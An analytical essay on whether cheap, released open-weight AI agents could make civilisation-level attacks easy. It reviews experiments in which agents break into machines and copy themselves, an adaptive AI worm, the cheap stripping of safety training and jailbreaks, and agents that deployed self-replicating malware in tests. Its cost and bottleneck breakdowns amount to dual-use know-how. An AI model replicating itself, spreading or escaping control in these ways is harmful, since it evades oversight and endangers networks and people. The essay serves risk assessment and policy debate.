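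*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 post by Seth Herd, supposes that developers learn to make AGIs obey their users and that these AGIs spread. Herd asks how long it will be "until someone tells their AGI to hide, self-improve, and take over". Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise sees the fundamental danger as the power that superintelligent AI would give people and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the risk because they find the idea of a rogue AI implausible.

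The easy-nukes argument depends on different conditions for each of these routes. In Herd's scenario, the released agent is itself the weapon. In Choussat's, a person could follow a model's advice without ever releasing an agent, but would still have to obtain materials and do the physical work. A careless owner could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending one.

### The argument step by step

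Put together from these sources, the argument that releasing agents creates an easy-nukes world has seven steps.

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. (Observation)
2. People can cheaply remove a published model's safety training. (Observation)
3. Running a model of any given ability gets cheaper, until ordinary people can afford a dangerous one. (Observed trend, extended by a forecast)
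4. The agent supplies the skill that its owner lacks. (Observation for some computer tasks, forecast for the most destructive ones)
5. The agent copies itself faster than people can remove the copies. (Forecast)
6. Somebody eventually launches such an agent. (Assumption)
7. The releases that people actually attempt do enough harm to devastate civilization. (Assumption)

A released model is hard to recall because it is a file, and people can store copies of it privately in any country. Choussat points out that governments have tried for decades to rid the internet of illegal material without success. Weights can also leak when a developer tries to keep them secret. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to an early Llama model, and within about a week the weights were on a public message board.

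**Safety training.** In an early example, Gopal and colleagues spent $200 modifying Llama 2 to remove its safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the site Hugging Face now carries thousands of versions of advanced open models without their safeguards. A group called DealignAI published such a version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, within about a week of the model's release.

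Companies can also screen requests and ban users. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 follow-up to the "no plan" post, points out that neither measure works on a model that people run on their own machines. Closed models have weak safeguards as well. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading ones. These are prompts that get around a model's restrictions on almost any subject. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that developers can repair closed models after release, unlike open-weight ones. The claim that nobody will invent safety training that survives tampering is still a forecast.

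The blogger jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, estimates that the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3-Flash costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, models people as weighing an AI capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more people find the capability worth acquiring, even if nobody's motives change.

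It is harder to forecast when a truly dangerous model will become cheap. Choussat uses an estimate that matching human scientific reasoning could take about ten billion times the computation behind GPT-4. He expects a leading company to be able to afford that much computation by the early 2030s, and its price to fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. But he describes the estimate as a soft ceiling, and much smaller models already outscore most virologists on written tests, so these dates could easily be too late.

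**Skill.** Soon after GLM-5.2, the predecessor to GLM-5.3, was released in June 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and found that its hacking ability was similar to that of a leading closed model from February, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. According to jyn, GLM-5.3-Flash needs so little human involvement that people can now run attacks in a loop, although turning a vague order into a working attack may still take a lot of help.

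In a test, staff at the research group Epoch AI used such a model, GLM-5.3, to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have had to get victims to visit the page. The claim that an agent could go further, and plan and complete a catastrophic attack alone, is a forecast.

Air and colleagues showed that an agent can copy itself through a chain of deliberately vulnerable machines. But the number of copies grows only if each one starts, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Below that rate, even an outbreak that begins with 1,000 copies dies out.

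The "no plan" post concludes that people will probably try every possible use of AI agents at least once, "no matter how risky or destructive it may be". Its evidence, ChaosGPT, is weak because the agent relied on a model on OpenAI's servers, to which the company could have cut off access, and its maker may not have expected it to succeed. Still, if millions of people could launch a destructive agent, it would be surprising if none did.

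The step concerning harm has the least support. Mcmurchie suggests that an AI might crash hundreds of planes by attacking air traffic control, but calls this and his other examples reckless guessing. Choussat's best historical example is a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in 2017. Attackers used it to cause more than $10 billion of damage, even though Microsoft had advance warning and could prepare a patch. That is about 0.01 per cent of annual world output, far below Bostrom's economic threshold.

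### Why an agent might be worse than a bomb

Unlike a bomb, an agent can keep acting after its launch and try another approach if one fails. Choussat expects a superintelligent AI with harmful goals to copy itself to distant servers, raise money and take over more computers, so shutting down the original would achieve little. In Herd's scenario, the agent also improves itself while it hides. If agents can do this, the harm from a release no longer depends on what the owner could afford or understand at launch, and one willing person might be enough to cause it.

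However, an agent needs computers and electricity for as long as it works, which gives defenders time to find and stop it, whereas nobody can interrupt an explosion after it has happened. The agent's persistence makes it more dangerous than a bomb only if it can survive the defenders' efforts.

The other difference is that people can make a published model more capable later, while better software does not make a stockpiled bomb more powerful. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 two months before GLM-5.3, which was a large improvement. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the newer model used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that developers do after a model has learned from its initial mass of text. A LessWrong reader of the "no plan" post made the same point about Llama 3, which Meta published in July 2024. The reader argued that by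 the following February people could cheaply train it to reason through problems at length, which had not been possible when it came out.

If that is right, a safety test before publication can only measure what a model can do with the methods available at the time. A developer could correctly judge its model harmless under those methods, and later methods could still make it dangerous. Mcmurchie adds that later safety advances do not reach old copies, while some of what an old model could help with, especially in biology, may be just as deadly in ten years.

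It is less certain how much outsiders can improve a released model. Z.ai improved its own model with its own staff and computers. Modest further training already changes what models do, but large gains may still need resources that few people have. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a stronger claim, which goes too far. He thinks people today can use an open model but can't improve on it, whereas in 2016 he and others feared that anyone with a leaked AI could become a leading developer. Defenders also improve in the meantime, so an upgraded old model may be more capable than before but less of a threat.

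### What would have to be true

The argument could succeed in two ways. First, a single release could be enough if the agent spreads or gains power faster than people can stop it. Such an agent would have to survive determined efforts to remove it and be able to turn control of computers into mass death or lasting economic collapse. Second, many releases could each do as much harm as the loss of a city. No agent would then have to spread indefinitely, but hundreds or thousands of attacks would have to succeed, which would require at least that many people willing to launch them.

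Present models do not seem harmful enough for the argument to apply to them. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats such warnings as a "falsifiable prediction". He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3 was published there was little public evidence of much change. After a wave of serious security flaws was revealed in October, he largely kept to this view but admitted he was nervous about it. A few months without a collapse are evidence against the claim that this level of hacking ability is enough for devastation, but weaker evidence about future agents that could spread on their own.

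The argument also depends on timing. Alexander expects criminals to cause smaller disasters first, after which governments will panic and ban open weights. He thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that this will get people's attention. He concedes that if AI improves fast enough, there may be no attack in between to serve as a warning. A ban would also leave every earlier model in circulation. So the argument succeeds only if the models already public when governments act are dangerous enough, or become so with later tools, or if the ban fails.

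The argument also assumes that defenders would fail despite having stronger AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks they would succeed. He expects that by the time a small developer publishes a dangerous model, perhaps in 2028, governments will have superintelligent AIs that would probably discover any terrorist group using it to build a bioweapon. The "no plan" post's author replies that this assumes worldwide surveillance of the people who use open models, which no country could impose alone and could hardly be ready in two years. Kokotajlo's answer works only if the strongest closed models are far enough ahead by then and someone is already using them for defence.

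## Two rival views: ordinary malware, or a different kind of vulnerability

Many security specialists think that defenders can cope with released agents without superintelligent AI. They see an agent that breaks into computers and copies itself as malware, which people have been fighting for decades. Someone could also accept that agents threaten civilization but deny that they resemble easy nukes. Easy nukes are a Type-1 vulnerability, which depends on people who are willing to cause destruction whatever the consequences, but most people who launch agents want to make money or save effort.

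Both the malware view and the comparison with easy nukes have many defenders in print. The other two readings, that agent release is a Type-2b vulnerability (many small harms) or a Type-0 one (an accident), are inferred from Bostrom's definitions, and no particular author has defended them.

### Released agents as malware

Air and colleagues' experiment, in which an agent copied itself through a chain of vulnerable machines, drew comparisons to ordinary malware in May 2026. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins said the mechanism was "very familiar to anyone who has studied malware in depth", because the agent carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "a worm with a planner attached". The agent had to copy about 119 gigabytes of weights to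 each new machine, which would probably stand out on a monitored company network. Watkins was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up the attacks they already make.

A month later, researchers at the University of Toronto and the security firm CleverHans described an AI worm that had spread through roughly 62 per cent of a simulated company network in a week. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) that many of the machines were deliberately vulnerable and that the network had no active endpoint defences, which monitor individual computers for signs of attack. He thought even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's scanning and repeated break-in attempts. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University recommended the usual precautions, such as prompt patching, strong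 passwords and a second form of identification at login.

Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology disagreed, in the same article, that patching would be enough: "Patch one hole, and it finds another." Older worms followed a script written in advance, often built around a single flaw, so one patch could protect every computer that installed it. The main difference is that the Toronto worm's model examined each machine and chose an attack to suit it. The worm's makers, on CleverHans' website, call this "a fundamentally new cybersecurity threat".

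Vazdar's conclusion was too strong for that worm. As Hutchins pointed out, the model chose among known flaws rather than discovering new ones, so it had much less to exploit on a fully patched machine with good passwords. But newer open models such as GLM-5.3 are much better at finding flaws, so a later worm might not have to rely on known ones.

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) explain that nobody can fully predict what an agent will do, what its actions will affect, or who will be able to use it. Older tools had some of these uncertainties, but not all three. A fuzzer, which feeds software strange inputs until something breaks, also finds faults its user did not expect, but it only lists them, and running one at scale takes equipment that mostly defenders have. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, gave many more people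 the means to break into computers, but its operator still chose the target. With these tools, limits on one kind of uncertainty could make up for the lack of limits on another. Happe and colleagues think this no longer works with agents. They expect attackers to benefit first, though defenders may gain in the long run.

The history of worms is the best evidence that societies can manage self-spreading software. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) recount that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly launched worms, which infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, launching worms became much harder for individuals, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Civilization was never in danger, even when many people had a self-spreading weapon and used it. But the same history supports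 one of Bostrom's premises, because many people were willing to release worms when they were easy to make. Halstead and Righetti expect many to do so again if AI makes it easy.

### The normal-technology argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the most general version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies take a long time to reorganize around new technology. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that this delay doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganize anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

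Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect developers to build a useful model that nobody can misuse. Suppose a criminal who wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password uses one model to collect public information about the employee and another to write a persuasive email. Neither task is harmful in itself, and the second model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences have to be "downstream" of the model, in email filters, browsers and operating systems. *AI security policy*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, reaches the same conclusion from a more pessimistic premise. It argues that existing models can already carry out sophisticated attacks and that nobody can practically stop skilled people from misusing open ones, so the only remaining option is to limit the effects.

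Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that defenders get the same tools, which is a common argument for publishing weights. The owners of a system can search it for flaws before an attacker does, and they usually have better access to it. Google, for example, added language models to its fuzzers and found potential security problems more effectively. Fuzzers had long been better than people at finding flaws, and anyone could download them, yet they became a standard part of defence.

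Software suits defenders for other reasons too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that a patch often takes only weeks to make, fixes the flaw completely and can reach computers automatically. By contrast, when a researcher described a weakness in the master-key systems of physical locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building.

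A lot of cheap hardware is more like those locks. Writing for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that within months, small models may be able to spread among devices such as off-brand TV boxes. Many of these devices rarely or never get a security update. Arntz (2026) notes in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that the experiments did not produce a model both capable enough to spread and small enough to run on its targets. He adds that criminals already control large networks of hijacked devices. Mirai and its descendants took over routers and security cameras and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic, and BADBOX 2.0 secretly routed other people's traffic through its victims' internet connections. Neither involved AI. These cases fit the malware view because none came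 close to devastating civilization, but they also suggest that managing malware can mean putting up with it indefinitely.

In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting access to AI, partly because it has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Bostrom's imaginary bomb is so dangerous because it lacks such a bottleneck too. They therefore accept much of his premise about how easily people could get the means to attack, and disagree with him mainly about how much harm an attack can do and whether anyone can block it.

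They also don't expect defence to happen by itself. They recall that when internet worms were new, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks unless somebody pays to protect them, and they call governments' record on this "underwhelming". They think societies can manage the danger but don't claim that this is already happening.

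*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, contends that several of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. That is a reason to trust their other forecasts less, but it does not show who will benefit from better hacking tools. The critique's other main objection, that biosecurity is the most concrete catastrophic risk, is more serious, because nobody can patch human bodies overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can protect those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This may well work, but the history of computer worms is no evidence that it will, so the malware comparison is convincing only for harm that an agent does through computers.

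### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether there is a trend towards easy nukes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post responding to an early version of Bostrom's paper. People often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or hacking, but Hanson had "yet to see anyone show a data series displaying such a trend". He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend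 in the damage that small actors do.

This is good evidence against the idea that mass destruction has been getting steadily easier, and it fits the record of bioterrorism, but it is much weaker evidence about a sudden change. In Bostrom's story, a graph of the damage done by individuals would have shown nothing unusual on the morning of Szilard's walk. Sandberg's explanation also suggests how AI could break the pattern. If destructive weapons have stayed out of reach because they need a large team, and agents learn to do the team's work, past data will be a poor guide. So far, agents can do a team's work only for some kinds of computer tasks.

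Hanson also worried about the remedy, stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom had written that he would say almost nothing about its disadvantages, partly because they were already well known. Hanson replied that anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for new reasons to want less. He cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". People can invent extreme scenarios on both sides, and he doubted that anyone can weigh them well against each other. He added that existing institutions seem to handle such scenarios especially badly, as in the political reaction to fears about nanotechnology. He would rather make governments more competent in general, so that people could have the benefits of governance with fewer of its disadvantages.

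This objection doesn't make an agent less dangerous, but it does mean that justifying drastic measures takes an estimate of how likely the disaster is, not just a vivid story. Bostrom's very high threshold for devastation answers only part of the objection, because it specifies how bad the harm must be but not how probable.

### Many small releases (Type-2b)

A Type-2b vulnerability comes from many people acting in their own interest, rather than from the few who would destroy civilization. Suppose an agent can earn its owner $20 a month by reselling tickets or sending advertisements. Checking its work would cost more than that, so the owner starts it and stops paying attention. The agent then harms strangers by sending millions of unwanted messages and working around the limits that websites set. Hundreds of millions of these agents might do significant harm, but an owner who shut down just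 one would lose the income without making the internet noticeably better.

Nielsen writes in his notes on Bostrom that many aspects of safety are public goods, which markets undersupply because the person who pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. He suggests taxing AI companies for harm from their products, including open-source models, and compares this to a carbon tax. The comparison makes the problem resemble Bostrom's own example of a Type-2b vulnerability, an extreme version of global warming.

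The closest idea in the AI literature is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" existential risk, which comes from AI-related harms that gradually weaken economic and political institutions rather than from a single takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it approvingly but point out that many of the harms in her account still come from attackers. They are more concerned about people and companies using AI to pursue their ordinary interests. Type-2b requires the same pattern of motives, although Narayanan and Kapoor are not discussing abandoned agents and think the resulting harms are unlikely to be existential.

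Slight harms from many agents are unlikely to add up to Bostrom's economic threshold. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so the threshold means losing over $50 trillion a year for more than a decade. If a billion unattended agents were running, each would have to do about $50,000 of damage a year on average, which is several times the world's output per person and not a slight harm. Slight harms could reach the threshold only if they made one another worse, for example if fraud became so common that people stopped trusting electronic payments and trade collapsed. That is conceivable, but there is little evidence that it is likely.

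Many small risks can also add up to a large one. An agent might usually do no damage but have a tiny chance of starting a catastrophe, and its owner might accept that chance for a small profit. If a million people each took an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. This does not fit Bostrom's categories neatly, because the one disastrous act would do more than slight damage. Type-2b still seems the closest match, because everyone involved has an ordinary motive, each adds only a little to the danger, and all of them would be safer if they could agree to stop.

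If this is the right description, punishment and taxes should work much better than they would against easy nukes. People who launch agents to earn $20 a month will stop if the expected fine is higher, and the police can trace them through the payments they receive. This approach stops working once an owner has abandoned the agent and it spends its earnings on its own servers, because nobody is collecting the money. A government would therefore have to collect the tax before launch, from the developer of the model or the company that rents out the computers.

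### A release that nobody expects to do harm (Type-0)

A Type-0 vulnerability requires no bad motive. In one of Bostrom's examples, a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists could easily have overlooked this. With AI agents, the harm might begin when a volunteer releases one to find and repair insecure devices. Something similar happened in 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm from infected computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was apparently meant to help.

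With agents, the harmful behaviour itself may also be unexpected. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reported on Anthropic's tests of how agents interact. If conflicting goals can lead agents to deploy such malware, several people could each release an agent that is harmless alone and together cause damage that none of them foresaw. Still, behaviour in a test falls far short of the devastation of civilization.

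Bostrom's definition covers only accidents that result from risks even well-coordinated people would have taken. Someone who releases a self-replicating agent now, after so many public warnings, could hardly claim that the danger was hidden. A developer that publishes a model might have a better claim, since later methods could make a harmless model dangerous. But if someone then deliberately used the model to cause the disaster, that last step would be Type-1.

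Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophes of this kind are unlikely because organizations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This reasonably describes how a bank or a hospital behaves, but it is much less reassuring about a hobbyist, who can release an agent without passing anyone's tests.

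They also class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by acting against its users' intentions, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But a speculative risk is not necessarily small, and the asteroid example is a good argument for doing the research.

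Whether a danger counts as Type-0 or Type-1 can depend on what people know about it. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a blaze that would spread across the sands, because burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The danger would be Type-0 if a chemist started the blaze by accident, but Type-1 if the inhabitants worked out the chemistry first, because anyone who wanted to destroy the planet could then do it deliberately. Similarly, a non-catastrophic accident with a released agent could show hostile people what to try next.

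### What each view predicts

The practical differences are in who causes the harm, how it develops over time and what reduces it.

| View | Main source of harm | Expected course | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | Criminals and states that direct their agents | Losses jump when a new capability spreads, then fall as defences improve | Patching, monitoring and arrests |
| Type-1 | A few people who accept any cost to themselves | Harm grows with the number of people able to act, up to attacks on the scale of a city | Stopping people before they act |
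| Type-2b | Many owners who each want a small gain | Harm grows with the number of unattended agents, perhaps without any single dramatic attack | Taxes, fines and liability |
| Type-0 | Somebody who expects no harm | Little or no warning before a disaster | Research and testing before release |

Both views predict a rise in attacks by people using AI, so a rise does not favour Type-1 over the malware view. Later events are more informative. Individuals launched major worms for about seven years before better security largely stopped them. If losses keep growing long after defenders have adopted equally good models, the malware view will be much less plausible. It will also be less plausible if an agent kills large numbers of people, even once, because no earlier malware has done so.

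The survey by Halstead and Righetti partly supports each view. They asked a small group of security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful exploits that major worms need. The respondents expected yearly damage from worms to rise to tens of billions of dollars, so they did not think defenders' gains would cancel out attackers'. But this damage is only about a thousandth of the loss that Bostrom's economic threshold requires. For worms that destroy data, at least, the estimates describe a much worse malware problem that is still nowhere near easy nukes.

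Testing the Type-2b reading would require finding out how much harm comes from agents whose owners meant none, and whether it grows as such agents become more common. The Type-0 reading is the hardest to test, because we would expect years without an incident whether or not a hidden danger exists. Hanson's warning about extreme cases therefore applies especially to this reading. Cheap research into possible accidents is easy to justify on the Type-0 reading, but worldwide surveillance is not.

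## How much money and skill a release takes

On all of these readings, the danger grows with the number of people able to release an agent, and that depends on how much money and skill a release takes. It is tempting to answer that it takes almost none, since anyone can download a model and start it. But a release can involve four different costs:

- **Launching** an agent means getting a model and a harness to work together and giving the agent a goal.
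- **Running** it means paying for the computer it uses.
- **Keeping it alive** means making sure that it carries on after its owner has walked away.
- **Making it spread** means getting it onto new machines faster than people remove it from old ones.

Bostrom's imaginary bomb takes no more money or skill once it is built, but an agent that stops after an hour may have achieved nothing. Agents that are cheap and easy to launch therefore resemble easy nukes only if they are also cheap and easy to keep running, or if they can do enormous harm in their first few hours.

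### Launching and running

Launching an agent costs very little. Air and colleagues used open-weight models and free, general-purpose harnesses to have an agent copy itself through a chain of machines. Their smaller models ran on a single A100, a data-centre processor that rents for $1–2 an hour. The largest needed two H100s, which are more powerful and rent for $5–8 an hour as a pair. The smaller models should fit on the best home graphics cards, so the owner of a powerful gaming computer might pay only for electricity.

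Running an agent for a long time costs more. One A100 costs about $720–1,440 for 30 days. Another option is to pay a company that hosts a model by the token (usually a word or part of one). AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, allows a model 100 million tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated company network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

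Buying tokens is cheaper than renting a processor, but it leaves the agent more dependent on others. Suppose again that an agent earns $20 a month. That pays for 10 to 20 hours on a rented A100, or about 1.7 billion tokens from V4-Pro at the price AISI estimated. The company selling the tokens can close the agent's account. An agent with its own copy of the weights avoids this risk, although the company that rents out the processor can still turn it off.

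### Keeping an agent alive

An agent can keep running without its owner only if the owner paid in advance or the agent earns or steals what it needs. Many people could afford to pay in advance, since $10,000 covers roughly 7 to 14 months on one A100. It is probably harder to keep the agent running through months of crashes, full disks and its own mistakes, even if no one tries to shut it down.

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, an early test of whether models can replicate themselves. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, though the models succeeded at many of the separate tasks. According to AISI, whose researchers built the tests,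 the models consistently did well at obtaining computers, for example by navigating a rental company's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep their access.

According to AISI, a model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together. Air and colleagues cite an AISI report in which success at self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. There is still little evidence about survival over months. Air and colleagues' chain of machines ran for less than three hours, and the longest runs of the Toronto worm lasted a week.

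### Breaking in and copying

Researchers at Fudan University reported in *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* that two fairly weak open-weight models made running copies of themselves on a separate filesystem in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The paper notes some gaps in the statistics. The agents in that line of work already had access to the place where they put the copy, but a released agent would have to rent a new machine or break into one.

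Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying as a single task, in more than 1,000 trials with different prompts, targets and agent setups. In the basic trial, an agent had to break into one prepared machine and install a model there. The trial counted as a success only if the new copy responded to requests. The table leaves out trials in which the model refused the task. The last number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

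| Model | Weights | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |

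The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Air and colleagues included them to estimate what open models could do once they caught up. Each model had few trials, so the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 50 per cent. But the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, released nine months later, is far too large to be due to chance.

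Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every trial it did not refuse, but left a working copy in only 16 per cent of those trials. Breaking into an easy target was no longer the main obstacle. Most failures came afterwards, in the routine work of moving large files and getting software to run. Three months later, Opus 4.6 was much better at this work.

Some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, refused in 77 of its 124 basic trials. Refusals would not stop a determined person for long, because people can cheaply remove a published model's safety training.

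### The bill for a chain of four machines

Qwen3.6-27B completed the chain's three jumps in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Three of the four machines had an A100 and the fourth had an H100. At the researchers' prices, the H100 machine would cost about $2.50–4 an hour and all four together $5.50–10, so renting them for the whole run would cost roughly $15–27. A real attacker would pay only for the first machine, about $3–5, and the victims would pay for the other three.

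That sum leaves out several things:

- **Finding victims.** The prompt gave the agent its target's name. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, and that have suitable processors, would probably be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory.
- **Suitable hardware.** Only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have a processor that can run the model, and the machine also needs enough free disk space.
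- **Defences.** The targets had none, and each stored login details for the whole machine where the agent could find them, which real web applications rarely do.
- **Failed attempts.** In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates for the first, second and third jumps were 19, 9 and 6 per cent.
- **Preparation.** Somebody had to write and test the prompts and the setup. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of the prompt.

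At those success rates, an agent that could keep trying after failures would need about 32 attempts on average to complete all three jumps. If each attempt took an hour on two H100s, the total would be roughly $160–260, about ten times the original bill but still well within most people's means in a rich country. The missing victims and defences matter much more, because a person can rent a server but can't simply buy a supply of badly protected machines with expensive processors. The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of the computing cost but hardly any information about the cost of spreading across the real internet.

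### A worm that runs on its victims' computers

The Toronto worm needs far fewer machines with expensive processors. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the worm installs a language model on any infected machine that can run one. Copies on weaker machines, such as office computers and cameras, send their prompts to that model. Only 5 of the 33 target machines in the test network counted as having a suitable processor, but the worm could also spread to the others.

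The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, using an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 GPU. On average, the worm broke into 23 machines and set up working copies on 20 of them. The press reported this result as 62 per cent.

Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing. They note that older worms such as WannaCry also spread at almost no cost. But an attack designed for a particular machine used to be expensive, because it took hours of an expert's time. The worm designs such attacks on its victims' computers, so a tailored attack costs the attacker no more than an automatic one.

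The main runs did not fully test that claim. Guan and colleagues had only 30 processors for several copies of the network, so the worm used a shared pool and did not have to set up the model on its victims. They tested that setup separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They say that sharing the processors did not increase how far the worm spread, but it may have made the worm faster.

The worm was still slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of replies from the model. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to break in succeeded. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the model chose a sensible approach but wrote faulty code. Other copies of the worm then tried again until one succeeded. These retries cost the attacker nothing, but on a defended network someone could notice any failed attempt. Every machine on the test network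 could also reach every other, which the researchers call a worst case.

The worm also broke into machines through flaws that became public only after its model was trained. When the researchers gave it published information about three such flaws, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded. An old model can therefore remain useful to an attacker as long as people keep publishing new flaws and others are slow to fix them.

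### Fifteen television boxes

Air and colleagues' agent and the Toronto worm both depended on data-centre processors. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a self-replicating model could run without them. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all, and split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model worked but was slow. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes.

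Even this speed might be enough for a worm that spreads slowly. If attacking one machine took 300 replies of 200 tokens each, the boxes would need nearly two days to generate them, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days.

In a second experiment, Zhou and Freeman placed an agent on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices and told it to spread. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and that it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The devices required no password or other authentication, so Zhou and Freeman treat these results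 as an upper bound.

Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' software started the agents, that the prompt told them to spread and that the devices were open to anyone. The first two objections matter to whether an AI will escape on its own initiative, but they have little force against deliberate release, because a person releasing an agent will start it and tell it what to do. The devices' lack of authentication is a serious weakness of the experiment in both cases. The two experiments also used different models, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

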